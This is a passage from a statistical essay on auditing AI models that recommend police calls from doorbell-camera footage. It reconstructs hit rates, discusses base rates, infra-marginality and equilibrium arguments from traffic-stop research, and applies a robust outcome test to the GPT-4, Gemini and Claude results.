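| | Majority-white: base rate | Majority-white: hit rate | Majority-minority: base rate | Majority-minority: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (answered only) | 25% | 52% | 40% | 68% |
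| Gemini | 32% | 45% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude | 32% | 35% | 49% | 49% |

GPT-4's decisions to call the police clearly correlate with crime, at least among the videos where it gave an answer. Gemini's correlate more weakly, and less in majority-minority neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones.

Claude's calls to the police barely tracked whether a video showed a crime. In majority-minority neighbourhoods, 263 of its 532 calls concerned crime videos, compared with about 262 if it had called at random. In majority-white neighbourhoods, it did slightly better, with 247 justified calls compared with 226 at random. The 14-point gap in its hit rates therefore mostly reflects the 17-point gap in base rates. This gap doesn't show how much evidence of crime Claude required in each place, because there is little sign that such evidence determined its calls, and darkness had a much larger effect on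 them.

Claude could apparently recognise some of the crimes. Of its 337 "yes" answers to the crime question, 189 were for videos of crimes, a hit rate of 56%, compared with 41% for the police question. So its weak results on the police question can't be entirely due to an inability to tell what was happening in the videos. Perhaps the police question made it more cautious on the homeowner's behalf, so that it recommended a call whenever a stranger was near the door.

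### Why the skin-tone comparison is impossible

The same reconstruction doesn't work for skin tone, because the appendix breaks down the answers by activity and neighbourhood but not by skin tone. It also doesn't give separate figures for how often the models recommended a call on crime videos of light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

The regression coefficient can't replace these numbers because it describes calls overall, while the hit rate depends on whether the missing calls would have been justified or needless. Gemini's coefficient, for example, is −0.06. Suppose that 39% of videos show a crime in both skin-tone groups, which is plausible because the researchers found a similar mix of activities. Suppose also that Gemini recommends calling the police for 58% of crime videos and 38% of crime-free videos of light-skinned people. Out of 1,000 such videos, 226 calls are justified and 232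 are needless, so the hit rate is 49%.

For 1,000 videos of dark-skinned people, the more exact coefficient of −0.059 means 59 fewer calls, which leaves 399. If all the missing calls would have been needless, the hit rate is 226 out of 399, or 57%. If they would all have been justified, it is 167 out of 399, or 42%. The published result is compatible with both, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether Gemini was harsher or more lenient towards dark-skinned people by the standard of the outcome test.

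The total number of police calls and the number made on crime videos, for each model and skin-tone group, would be enough to calculate the hit rates. The researchers must have had these counts to run their regressions, so anyone repeating the study could publish them without extra work.

### Three answers are not three observations

The counts above make the dataset look larger than it is. Gemini's 1,284 recommendations to call the police come from at most 928 videos, and if it recommended a call for a video at least once, it usually did so all three times. Repeating the question shows how consistent a model is, but adds almost no information about how it would treat other videos. If annotators mistook a neighbour collecting a parcel for a thief, the hit rate counts that mistake up to three times.

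Claude recommended calling the police in 46.6% of answers about crime videos and 43.0% of answers about other videos, a difference of 3.5 percentage points before rounding. Jain and colleagues first tested this difference as if every answer were independent and found it statistically significant. Under that assumption, the standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate, is about 1.9 points.

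They clustered the standard errors in their regressions by video to allow for the similarity of answers about the same video. This raised the standard error to 3.2 points, and the difference was no longer significant. The ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error implies that three answers from Claude carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

Other results remain statistically significant after the correction but look less certain. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.000015 for Gemini's higher call rate on crime videos in majority-white neighbourhoods. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The clustered errors raise it to about 0.007.

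Dividing the number of calls by three is a simple and slightly cautious way to handle this. Gemini's calls then count as 250 videos from majority-white neighbourhoods and 178 from majority-minority ones. The gap in its hit rates is about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 21. For Claude, the gap is 14 points, with an interval from 5 to 24. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, but it is still unclear what the gaps mean.

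GPT-4 gave about two answers for each of the 257 videos it answered, so its 109 calls come from only about 52 videos. The gap is 16 points, but the interval, roughly −10 to +42, is too wide to be useful.

### How large a gap could the skin-tone comparison reveal?

Even if the missing counts were available, the sample would reveal only large differences between skin-tone groups. At a call rate of about 45%, Gemini or Claude would recommend calling the police for roughly 120 of the 268 videos of dark-skinned people and 300 of the 660 videos of light-skinned people.

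Analysts usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The smallest gap that meets this standard is approximately

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p* is the overall hit rate and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of called videos in the two groups. With a hit rate of 50%, the result is 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/120 + 1/300)), or about 15 percentage points.

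If 50% of a model's calls about light-skinned people were justified but only 42% of its calls about dark-skinned people, a study of this size would probably miss the difference, even though most people would want to know about it. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the hit rates are equal.

The smallest detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an auditor would need about nine times as many videos to detect a gap of 5 points, or roughly 8,500 with the same mix of groups. Running the models more often on the same 928 videos wouldn't help. The original collection of more than half a million posts is large enough, but people would have to annotate the extra videos.

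### How well do newer models read such footage?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on current models. The hit rates above come from three models that were replaced long ago, and they may be wrong for a camera system sold today.

The closest newer work uses text instead of video. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), eleven language models judged the urgency of emergency calls from transcripts that either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. In one scenario, a man follows the caller home at night, and mentioning that he was Black made the English-language ratings less urgent. Another scenario had the opposite result, so averaging across scenarios would have hidden both effects.

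Several recent video benchmarks measure accuracy but not bias. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,203 home-camera videos from YouTube. Some of the researchers worked at Wyze, a camera maker. The models had to detect whether a video showed anything abnormal, which included falls and wild animals as well as crimes. About 54% of the videos counted as abnormal, so flags chosen at random would have been right about 54% of the time.

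Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 81% of the abnormal videos, and its hit rate, the share of its flags that were correct, was 70%. When the researchers defined an anomaly and asked it to describe the video and explain its reasoning before answering, it flagged 60% of the abnormal videos and its hit rate rose to 83%. With the same change, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from flagging 26% of the abnormal videos to 64%, while its hit rate stayed at 84%.

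Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found a similar sensitivity in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model. Given three-second surveillance clips and a short prompt written by a person, the model flagged only 5% of the abnormal clips, and 94% of its flags were correct. Adding a list of the kinds of anomaly to look for, such as fighting, raised the share of abnormal clips flagged to 36% and lowered the share of correct flags to 89%. A company can therefore change its hit rate considerably by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model, so the audit should use the product's actual prompt.

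Police body cameras are a harder test because the camera shakes and people crowd in front of it. For *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected public body-camera recordings and labelled police and civilian actions second by second. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that the best of 12 models correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. Chung said even 95% accuracy would be too low for real use. The models named in the article and the paper, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

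Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested more recent models on 27 British body-camera recordings, with the models listing events such as handcuffing or a search. They counted an event as unsupported if the recording didn't back it up:

| System | Event detection score (out of 100) | Unsupported events |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% |
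| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% |

The score combines how many real events a system found with how many of its reported events were correct. All the systems did worse on long recordings and on recordings of mostly shouting or crowd noise. The sample is tiny and contains mainly serious incidents that reached the news.

Unsupported events matter for an outcome test because a model that reports a break-in nobody attempted may recommend a needless call even if its threshold is high. If such mistakes are more common in one group's videos, for instance because more of those videos were filmed in poor light, that group's hit rate will fall even if the model applies the same threshold to every group. Mustafa and Husain did not label the race or ethnicity of the people filmed and warn that their results can't rule out a disparity.

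*OpenHome* (2026), the newest benchmark, is closer to the doorbell setting. It tests 32 models on 1,118 smart-home clips, with questions about what a person intends and how the homeowner should respond. Even the strongest model had trouble with counting and with the order of events. Order can matter a great deal at a front door, because a video of someone delivering a parcel contains much the same frames as a video of someone taking one. The gap between the best closed models and those with freely downloadable weights was largest on the questions about intent, evidence and the right response. So a camera company that chooses a downloadable model to save money may lose the most accuracy on the judgments closest to a decision to call the police.

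## How different crime rates between neighbourhoods distort the comparison

The two kinds of neighbourhood in the Ring sample have different base rates, 32% and 49%, so their hit rates would differ even if a model made mistakes equally often in both. Where there is less crime, the model receives more videos of harmless visits, so it has more chances to make needless calls and fewer to make justified ones.

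### How the base rate affects the hit rate

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of crime videos on which the model recommends a call. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the same share for crime-free videos. If a model receives *N* videos and the base rate is *b*, then *N* × *b* videos show a crime, and the model makes *N* × *b* × TPR justified calls. It also makes *N* × (1 − *b*) × FPR needless ones. Dividing the justified calls by all calls gives

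hit rate = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% in two neighbourhoods, and receives 1,000 videos from each:

| | Low-crime neighbourhood | High-crime neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% |
| Crime videos | 50 | 200 |
| Crime-free videos | 950 | 800 |
| Justified calls | 30 | 120 |
| Needless calls | 95 | 80 |
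| Hit rate | 24% | 60% |

The model is as likely to call the police on a harmless visitor in one neighbourhood as in the other, and the same is true for a burglar. Someone who reads the outcome test naively would still conclude that the model is heavily biased against the low-crime neighbourhood.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The ratio of justified to needless calls is *b*/(1 − *b*) multiplied by TPR/FPR. The first factor depends only on how common crime is in the videos, and the second depends on how well the model separates crimes from harmless visits. In the example, the second factor is 6 in both neighbourhoods. The odds of a crime are 1 to 19 in one and 1 to 4 in the other, so the odds that a call is justified are 6 to 19 and 6 to 4.

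### The Ring hit rates at a common base rate

An auditor can calculate what the hit rates would have been if both kinds of neighbourhood had the same base rate. Statisticians call this standardising. A natural choice is 39.3%, the base rate of the whole sample. In majority-white neighbourhoods, Gemini had a true-positive rate of 64.7% and a false-positive rate of 38.1%, so its standardised hit rate is

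(0.647 × 0.393) / (0.647 × 0.393 + 0.381 × 0.607) ≈ 52%.

The same calculation works for the other models, with the rates from Jain and colleagues:

| | TPR | FPR | Actual hit rate | Standardised hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, majority-white | 35% | 11% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-4, majority-minority | 42% | 14% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemini, majority-white | 65% | 38% | 45% | 52% |
| Gemini, majority-minority | 52% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
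| Claude, majority-white | 48% | 42% | 35% | 43% |
| Claude, majority-minority | 45% | 45% | 49% | 40% |

GPT-4's 16-point gap almost disappears, and the gaps for Gemini and Claude reverse. The apparent bias against majority-white neighbourhoods therefore came from their lower base rate.

The evidence for a bias in the other direction is weak. If each video counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +13 for Gemini's standardised gap of 6 points, and from about −4 to +10 for Claude's gap of 3 points. A regression in the paper's appendix gives somewhat firmer evidence about Gemini. The difference between Gemini's true- and false-positive rates was 14 points larger in majority-white neighbourhoods (standard error 6 points), which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

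The 39.3% base rate affects the size of the standardised gap but not its direction, because the direction depends only on which neighbourhood has the higher TPR/FPR. At a base rate of 1%, which may be closer to ordinary doorbell footage, Gemini's hit rates would be 1.7% in majority-white neighbourhoods and 1.3% in majority-minority ones.

### What standardising assumes

Standardising assumes that the true- and false-positive rates would stay the same if the base rate changed. That would be reasonable if one neighbourhood had more crimes of the same kinds, filmed equally clearly. But the kinds of crime can differ too, and models respond to them differently. Gemini recommended calling the police in 82% of its answers about vehicle break-ins, 57% about home break-ins and 52% about thefts, so its true-positive rate in a neighbourhood depends on which crimes happen there.

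The published counts don't break the activities down by type of neighbourhood, but they show how much an uneven split could matter. In the most extreme case, all 62 vehicle break-ins happened in majority-white neighbourhoods. If Gemini had then treated each type of crime the same way everywhere, its true-positive rates would have been about 63% there and 53% in majority-minority neighbourhoods, close to the actual 65% and 52%. The real split was presumably less lopsided, but even a moderate imbalance could explain part of the difference.

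Differences in harmless visits can also distort the comparison. Gemini recommended a call in 65% of its answers about people who left the entrance immediately, but in 27% of those about people who waited. A neighbourhood where couriers drop parcels and leave immediately would have a higher false-positive rate than one where they wait for a signature. An auditor with the full data could standardise for the mix of activities, the time of day and the base rate.

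Even after these adjustments, a gap in standardised hit rates would show a difference in accuracy, which isn't the same as a difference in thresholds. If a model lowers its threshold for the same set of videos, it makes more correct calls and more mistaken ones, so its true- and false-positive rates both rise. Gemini's true-positive rate was 13 points lower in majority-minority neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, while its false-positive rate was 1 point higher. A lower threshold alone would not produce this pattern. It looks more as if Gemini was worse at telling crimes from harmless visits in majority-minority neighbourhoods, or the videos from them were harder to judge.

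### Infra-marginality

Hit rates can also mislead when every decision follows the same threshold exactly. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers can easily distinguish two types of white driver, those with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and those with a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose risk is at least 10%, whatever their race, so their hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against Black drivers, even though the officers applied the same standard to everyone.

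The hit rate is the average risk of everybody above the threshold. In the notation of *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), this is E[*P* | *P* > *t*], where *P* is the risk and *t* the threshold. Becker's argument is about marginal cases, where the risk is close to *t*. The example has no such cases, since nobody's risk is near 10%. The officers could have used a threshold of 5% for white drivers and 45% for Black drivers and still searched exactly the same people. The hit rates would then have suggested bias against Black drivers, even though the officers required far more evidence before searching them.

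According to Simoiu and colleagues, the legal scholar Ian Ayres was the first to discuss this problem in detail, though some researchers on lending knew of it in the early 1990s. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, distinguishes it from a second problem, "subgroup validity", which arises when a clue predicts crime in one group but not in another. For example, peering into parked cars may be a good sign of theft on one street, while on another most people who do it are looking for a taxi they ordered. A model that treats the clue the same way on both streets will have a lower hit rate on the second. Ayres nevertheless thinks that outcome tests can provide credible evidence of racial profiling, especially alongside other evidence that police decisions burden minorities without justification.

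Infra-marginality is still a problem in newer uses of the test. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of decisions to accept academic papers, describes it as the test's classic failure. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) explains how it affects loans. If a lender approves every applicant whose risk of default is below 10%, the default rates of approved borrowers will generally differ between groups, because some groups have more borrowers at 2% and others more at 9%. Comparing the lender's profits instead of default rates reduces the problem, because a lender can charge riskier borrowers more interest. If its estimates of risk are accurate, the average return should be similar for each group. Police calls have no such adjustment, because a visitor whose video has a risk of 45% gets the same patrol car as one at 95%.

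### Why equal base rates are not enough

Choosing neighbourhoods with the same base rate doesn't solve the problem, because the spread of risk matters too. Suppose a model applies a threshold of 30% to 100 videos from each of two neighbourhoods:

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Videos above the threshold | 20 with a risk of 90% | 40 with a risk of 40% |
| Videos below the threshold | 80 with a risk of 5% | 60 with a risk of 10% |
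| Base rate | 22% | 22% |
| Call rate | 20% | 40% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |

A's cameras might be well placed and well lit, so the model can usually tell what is happening. B's cameras might be dim or badly angled, so more videos look somewhat suspicious and few look clearly criminal. Both the call rates and the hit rates then suggest a double standard against B, but there isn't one. The remedy would be better lighting rather than a higher threshold.

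Simoiu and colleagues draw two pairs of risk distributions to show that the data may not reveal even the direction of the bias. In both pairs, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. In the first pair, the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so the officers are biased against red drivers, as both tests suggest. In the second pair, it is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the officers are biased against blue drivers. The base rates in the second pair are almost equal, about 35% for red drivers and 34% for blue drivers according to the parameters of the curves. But risk varies much more among blue drivers in this pair, which makes the guilty ones easier to identify and raises the hit rate despite the lower threshold.

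### Error rates depend on the risk distribution too

If base rates distort hit rates, it may seem better to compare true- and false-positive rates directly. These rates don't depend mechanically on the base rate, but they are also averages over videos with different levels of risk. Return to the example in which neighbourhoods A and B share a threshold of 60% and B simply has more high-risk videos:

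| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with a risk of 80% | 20 | 40 |
| Videos with a risk of 10% | 80 | 60 |
| Base rate | 24% | 38% |
| True-positive rate | 16 of 24 (67%) | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| False-positive rate | 4 of 76 (5%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate standardised to a base rate of 31% | 85% | 75% |

The actual hit rates are equal, but the error rates differ, so standardising the hit rates creates a 10-point gap. Standardising works in this section's first example because the model there has the same error rates everywhere, but it fails here because the model has the same threshold everywhere, which leads to different error rates. An auditor who doesn't know which description fits the model better can't tell whether standardising has removed a distortion or introduced one.

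Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, make a similar objection to a recent measure of discrimination from economics. In US law, disparate impact covers policies that burden a minority without good reason, whatever their intention. David Arnold and colleagues proposed measuring it in bail decisions by comparing error rates between racial groups, weighted by how common misconduct is among all defendants. For police calls, the equivalent measure is the gap in true-positive rates multiplied by the overall base rate, plus the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by one minus the base rate. In the last table, that comes to about 11 points against neighbourhood B.

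Grossman and colleagues ask readers to imagine a judge who can perfectly separate risky defendants from the rest and detains only the risky ones. Error rates would usually differ between racial groups, so comparing them would indicate discrimination even though the judge is balancing public safety and defendants' rights as well as anyone could. They conclude that error rates are generally unsuitable for assessing disparate impact.

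That seems right as an argument about double standards, but the false-positive rate still matters to the people filmed. A harmless visitor in neighbourhood B is more than twice as likely to trigger a call as one in neighbourhood A. A company could reasonably want to reduce that burden, for instance by improving its cameras, even if its model applies the same threshold everywhere.

### Comparing skin tones within one area

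An auditor can avoid some of these problems by comparing people with light and dark skin in the same area. Both groups face the same local crime rate and are filmed by similar cameras, and the same residents decide which videos to post. In the Ring sample, the two skin-tone groups probably had similar base rates too.

Police data suggest that location can explain some of the racial gap in hit rates, though perhaps less than expected. In *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Sanga (2009) analyzed 15,907 Maryland State Police searches whose locations an algorithm could identify. The hit rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black drivers than for white drivers. Comparing drivers in the same location reduced the gap to 7.7 points, so location explained about a fifth of it. Sanga warns that the locations were imprecise, which would make the effect of location look too small.

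Controlling for location can also hide discrimination. Sanga notes that police managers might order officers to search minority neighbourhoods more than is efficient. Similarly, an AI model might have a lower threshold for calling the police in majority-minority neighbourhoods. Residents with light and dark skin there would face the same low threshold, so a comparison within the neighbourhood would show no bias, even though most of the people affected might have dark skin. The auditor therefore needs to compare the groups both with and without controlling for location.

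Infra-marginality can occur within a single area too. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of stopped Black drivers and 2% of stopped white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely a driver had to be to have contraband before police would search, and found a lower threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%).

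The researchers think the difference arose because more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and such searches found contraband 52% of the time. These easy cases raised the average hit rate for Black drivers and hid the weaker evidence behind other searches. The explanation is plausible, but Raleigh is not a proven case because the estimated thresholds depend on the model's assumptions.

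Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty people. Similarly, a dark-skinned visitor who expects the neighbours to be suspicious might leave quickly when nobody answers the door, and Gemini often recommended calling the police about people who left quickly. Poor night footage could also make the actions of dark-skinned people harder to see. In either case, more videos of dark-skinned people would have a middling risk, and their hit rate could be lower even if base rates and thresholds were the same across groups.

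### The equilibrium defence of the outcome test

Economists have also tried to show that infra-marginality need not arise in police searches. Knowles, Persico and Todd argue in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (1999, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2001) that drivers respond to the chance of a search. If police always searched a certain type of driver, those drivers would stop carrying drugs, and searching them would become pointless. If police never searched them, more would carry drugs, and searching them would become worthwhile. Police and drivers keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing their behaviour, which economists call an equilibrium.

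Suppose a driver gains 1 unit from carrying drugs without a search and loses 4 units if police search the car. The driver is indifferent when the chance of a search is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Another type of driver, who gains 2 units and risks the same loss, is indifferent when the chance is 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

Suppose police think a search is just worth making when it has a 30% chance of finding drugs. They will search any type of driver who carries drugs more often than that, and leave alone any type who carries them less often. If there are two types of driver, both carry drugs exactly 30% of the time in equilibrium. Police search one type more often, but those searches aren't more successful.

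This removes the gap between average and marginal cases. Every driver whom police might search has the same risk, and that risk equals the threshold, so the hit rate measures the threshold directly. Prejudiced officers would accept a lower hit rate for the group they dislike. To run the test, the analyst needs only the race of each searched driver and the result of each search. If the theory is right, unprejudiced police should also have equal hit rates across sex and every other characteristic, which researchers can check.

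Knowles and colleagues tested this on 1,590 searches that Maryland police made on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. The state had to keep the records after the American Civil Liberties Union sued over racial profiling. About 63% of the searched drivers were Black, compared with about 18% of motorists on that road. Police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Neither the difference between Black and white drivers nor that between women (36%) and men (32%) was statistically significant. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the searches of Black drivers were consistent with police trying to find as many drugs as possible, but that the lower rate for Hispanic drivers, based on only 97 searches, suggested prejudice.

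The conclusion about Black drivers didn't hold across the state. Interstate 95 accounted for only about a third of the searches in the records, and when Sanga included the rest for the same period, the hit rate was 35% for white drivers and 29% for Black drivers. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on the road that the lawsuit was about.

Other critics reject the theory itself. According to Simoiu and colleagues, the criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer object that it requires drivers and officers to be rational, and drivers to know exactly how likely police are to search them. In *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, Engel (2008) argues that available data can't capture everything that motivates an officer's search. She concludes that nobody should use the outcome test to decide whether a police agency engages in racial profiling, though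 it can help to show whether disparities exist. In the same journal issue, Persico and Todd (2008) defend the test in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, again using the Maryland data.

Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that police don't see every car, and the theory also fails once we account for this. Suppose police see one car in ten. Even if they search every suspicious driver they see, the chance of a search is only 10%. The driver in the example, who needs a 20% chance to be deterred, will then always carry drugs. If such drivers are more common in one group, unprejudiced police will have a higher hit rate for that group, and equal hit rates can hide prejudice. Dharmapala and Ross found that the Maryland data were consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour, depending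 on which equilibrium they assumed.

### Do people on doorsteps respond to the model?

The theory applies only if people adjust their behaviour to the decision-maker. The people in the Ring videos could not have adjusted to the three models, because they came to the door in 2019, years before the models existed.

People would also find it difficult to adjust to a deployed model. A thief may see a camera but not know which model analyzes the footage, what prompt the company uses or how often the model recommends a call for someone who looks like them. The company can change all of these overnight with a software update. Most visitors are delivering parcels or looking for a friend, so they have no planned crime to abandon when the chance of a call rises.

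The model would also have to adjust its decisions based on their results, and an ordinary vision-language model doesn't. In the theory, police notice when searches of one type of driver stop succeeding, and search other drivers instead. A model normally receives no information about whether its calls were justified, and it will give similar answers to similar videos until somebody retrains it or changes the prompt.

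In an appendix, Knowles and colleagues model drivers who don't react to the chance of a search. Unprejudiced police then search everyone above a certain level of suspicion, and only the marginal drivers, those right at the cutoff, have equal risk across groups. Drivers above the cutoff can have any higher risk, so average hit rates can differ between groups even without prejudice, which is the infra-marginality problem. This model is closer to the situation at a front door.

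They also suggest a way to tell the two versions apart, given enough data. If drivers respond to searches, the hit rate should be the same for all types of driver that police search. If they don't, it should be higher for drivers who look more suspicious. An auditor of an AI model could, for example, compare calls about people who walked up to the door with calls about people who climbed over a fence. If the calls about fence-climbers were justified far more often, the equilibrium argument would not apply, and the auditor couldn't treat the average hit rate as the model's threshold.

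Some thieves might still adapt if one system became very common. For example, GPT-4 sometimes cited a high-visibility vest as a reason not to call the police, so thieves could learn to wear one. The vest would then become a weaker sign of innocence, but the hit rates would move towards the theory's prediction only if the company noticed the missed thefts and changed the model.

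## Tests that combine call rates with hit rates

People at a front door don't adjust to the model as the equilibrium theory requires, so a hit rate alone can't reveal the model's threshold. A call rate alone can't either, so several researchers have combined the two. Their methods need only three counts for each group: the videos the model received, the calls it made, and the calls that were justified.

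### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a test that combines decision rates with hit rates in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Applied to police calls, the test supports inferring a lower threshold for a group only if the model recommends calling the police more often for that group than for another and those calls are justified less often. If the group with more frequent calls also has a higher share of justified calls, the test is inconclusive.

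The rule works if the risk distributions meet a condition called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Suppose an auditor mixes the videos from neighbourhoods A and B and sorts them by risk. The condition holds if B's share of the videos only rises, or only falls, from the lowest risk to the highest. B might supply 40% of the videos with a risk near 10%, 50% of those near 50%, and 70% of those near 90%. It can't supply 40%, then 70%, then 40% again. In symbols, if *f*_A(*r*) and *f*_B(*r*) describe how common each level of risk *r* is in the two neighbourhoods, the ratio

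*f*_B(*r*) / *f*_A(*r*)

must never switch between rising and falling as *r* increases.

To prove the result, Gaebler and Goel assume the opposite, that the threshold in B is at least as high as in A. They then show that B can't have both a higher call rate and a lower hit rate:

- If B has the lower base rate, the condition implies that no more of B's videos than of A's lie above any given level of risk. With equal thresholds, the model would call no more often in B than in A, and a higher threshold in B would only reduce its calls. So B can't have the higher call rate.
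- If B has the higher base rate, the condition implies that B's videos above any given level of risk are at least as risky, on average, as A's. With equal thresholds, B's hit rate would be at least as high as A's, and a higher threshold in B would only raise it. So B can't have the lower hit rate.

One of the two comparisons is therefore always reliable, and the base rates determine which. A higher call rate is enough to show a lower threshold in the neighbourhood with the lower base rate, and a lower hit rate is enough in the neighbourhood with the higher base rate. With traffic stops, nobody knows how many unsearched drivers carried contraband, so the analyst needs both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate.

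The proof assumes a sharp threshold. Gaebler and Goel extend it to decision-makers who become gradually more likely to act as risk rises, provided they are about equally sensitive to risk in both groups.

### Simulations and police searches in California

Real data never meet the condition exactly, so Gaebler and Goel checked how closely they come. They estimated risk for applicants to an online lender, law students taking the bar exam, defendants awaiting trial, and people stopped by the police. In each dataset they compared white people with Black people and with Hispanic people, and the condition approximately held in every comparison. The estimates are rough, partly because the outcome is often missing. For instance, a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan.

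They then simulated decisions on these data with every combination of thresholds for the two groups, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of risk. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When they differed, it often detected the difference and nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test was often wrong, and sometimes indicated bias against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. The robust test's main drawback is that it is often inconclusive, especially when base rates differ a lot, as they do between the two kinds of neighbourhood in the Ring sample.

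Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 Californian police agencies made in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband on them less often. The same was true for Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find that result hard to reconcile with earlier research on police discrimination.

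The test shows the direction of a double standard but not its size. It also needs unbiased records of which decisions proved justified. It is fairly safe to assume that records of contraband are unbiased, but less safe to assume this for break-ins labeled by annotators who can see the person's skin color.

### The robust outcome test on the Ring counts

For the three models in the Ring study, the counts from Jain and colleagues and the hit rates reconstructed above give these results:

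| | Call rate, majority-white | Call rate, majority-minority | Hit rate, majority-white | Hit rate, majority-minority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (answered only) | 17.1% | 25.2% | 52% | 68% | Inconclusive |
| Gemini | 46.6% | 45.4% | 45% | 56% | Lower threshold in majority-white |
| Claude | 43.8% | 45.2% | 35% | 49% | Inconclusive |

Gemini is the only model for which call rates and hit rates suggest bias in the same direction. But majority-white neighbourhoods have the lower base rate, so we would expect a lower hit rate there even without bias, and the result depends entirely on the call rates. These differ by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +8 points if each video counts once. An auditor would need more than 50,000 videos to detect a 1.2-point difference reliably.

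Claude's result is just as fragile. If the auditor drops ambiguous answers, Claude's call rates become 80.5% in majority-white neighbourhoods and 78.5% in majority-minority ones. Its hit rates don't change, so it gets the same result as Gemini.

A model that flipped a coin for every video would be equally unstable. Its hit rates would be close to the base rates, which are lower in majority-white neighbourhoods, and its call rates would differ only by chance. An auditor who ignored sampling error would conclude about half the time that the model had a lower threshold in those neighbourhoods. Requiring the gaps in both call rates and hit rates to be statistically significant would prevent most of these false alarms. Chance matters less in the Californian data, which average 50,000 stops per agency.

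### When a model judges one area better than another

The condition on risk distributions can fail when clearer footage makes crimes easier to recognise in one area. Many videos from that area then have a very high or very low risk, and few fall in between. As a result, the area supplies a larger share of the low-risk and high-risk videos than of the medium-risk ones.

The earlier example of a well-lit and a dim neighbourhood with the same threshold has this problem. The dim one had the higher call rate and the lower hit rate, so the robust test would wrongly infer a lower threshold there. The test would also fail on the second pair of curves from Simoiu and colleagues, in which police searched red drivers more often and less successfully, although blue drivers faced the lower threshold. Calculated from the parameters of those curves, the ratio of blue to red drivers falls as risk increases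 to about 36% and then rises.

In the Ring data, Gemini separated crimes from harmless visits better in majority-white neighbourhoods. If that was because the footage there was clearer, the condition probably fails. But clearer footage is not an obvious explanation for Gemini's result, because that result concerns the neighbourhoods where it did better, while the false alarms in the examples above concern the group whose risk is harder to judge.

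It is also possible that the same evidence affected Gemini's recommendations less in majority-minority neighbourhoods. Its chance of recommending a call would then rise more slowly with risk there than in majority-white neighbourhoods. It might recommend calls less often for clear burglaries in majority-minority neighbourhoods, but more often for harmless visits. Neither kind of neighbourhood would have a consistently lower threshold, so the extended proof would not apply.

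### A recent use in peer review

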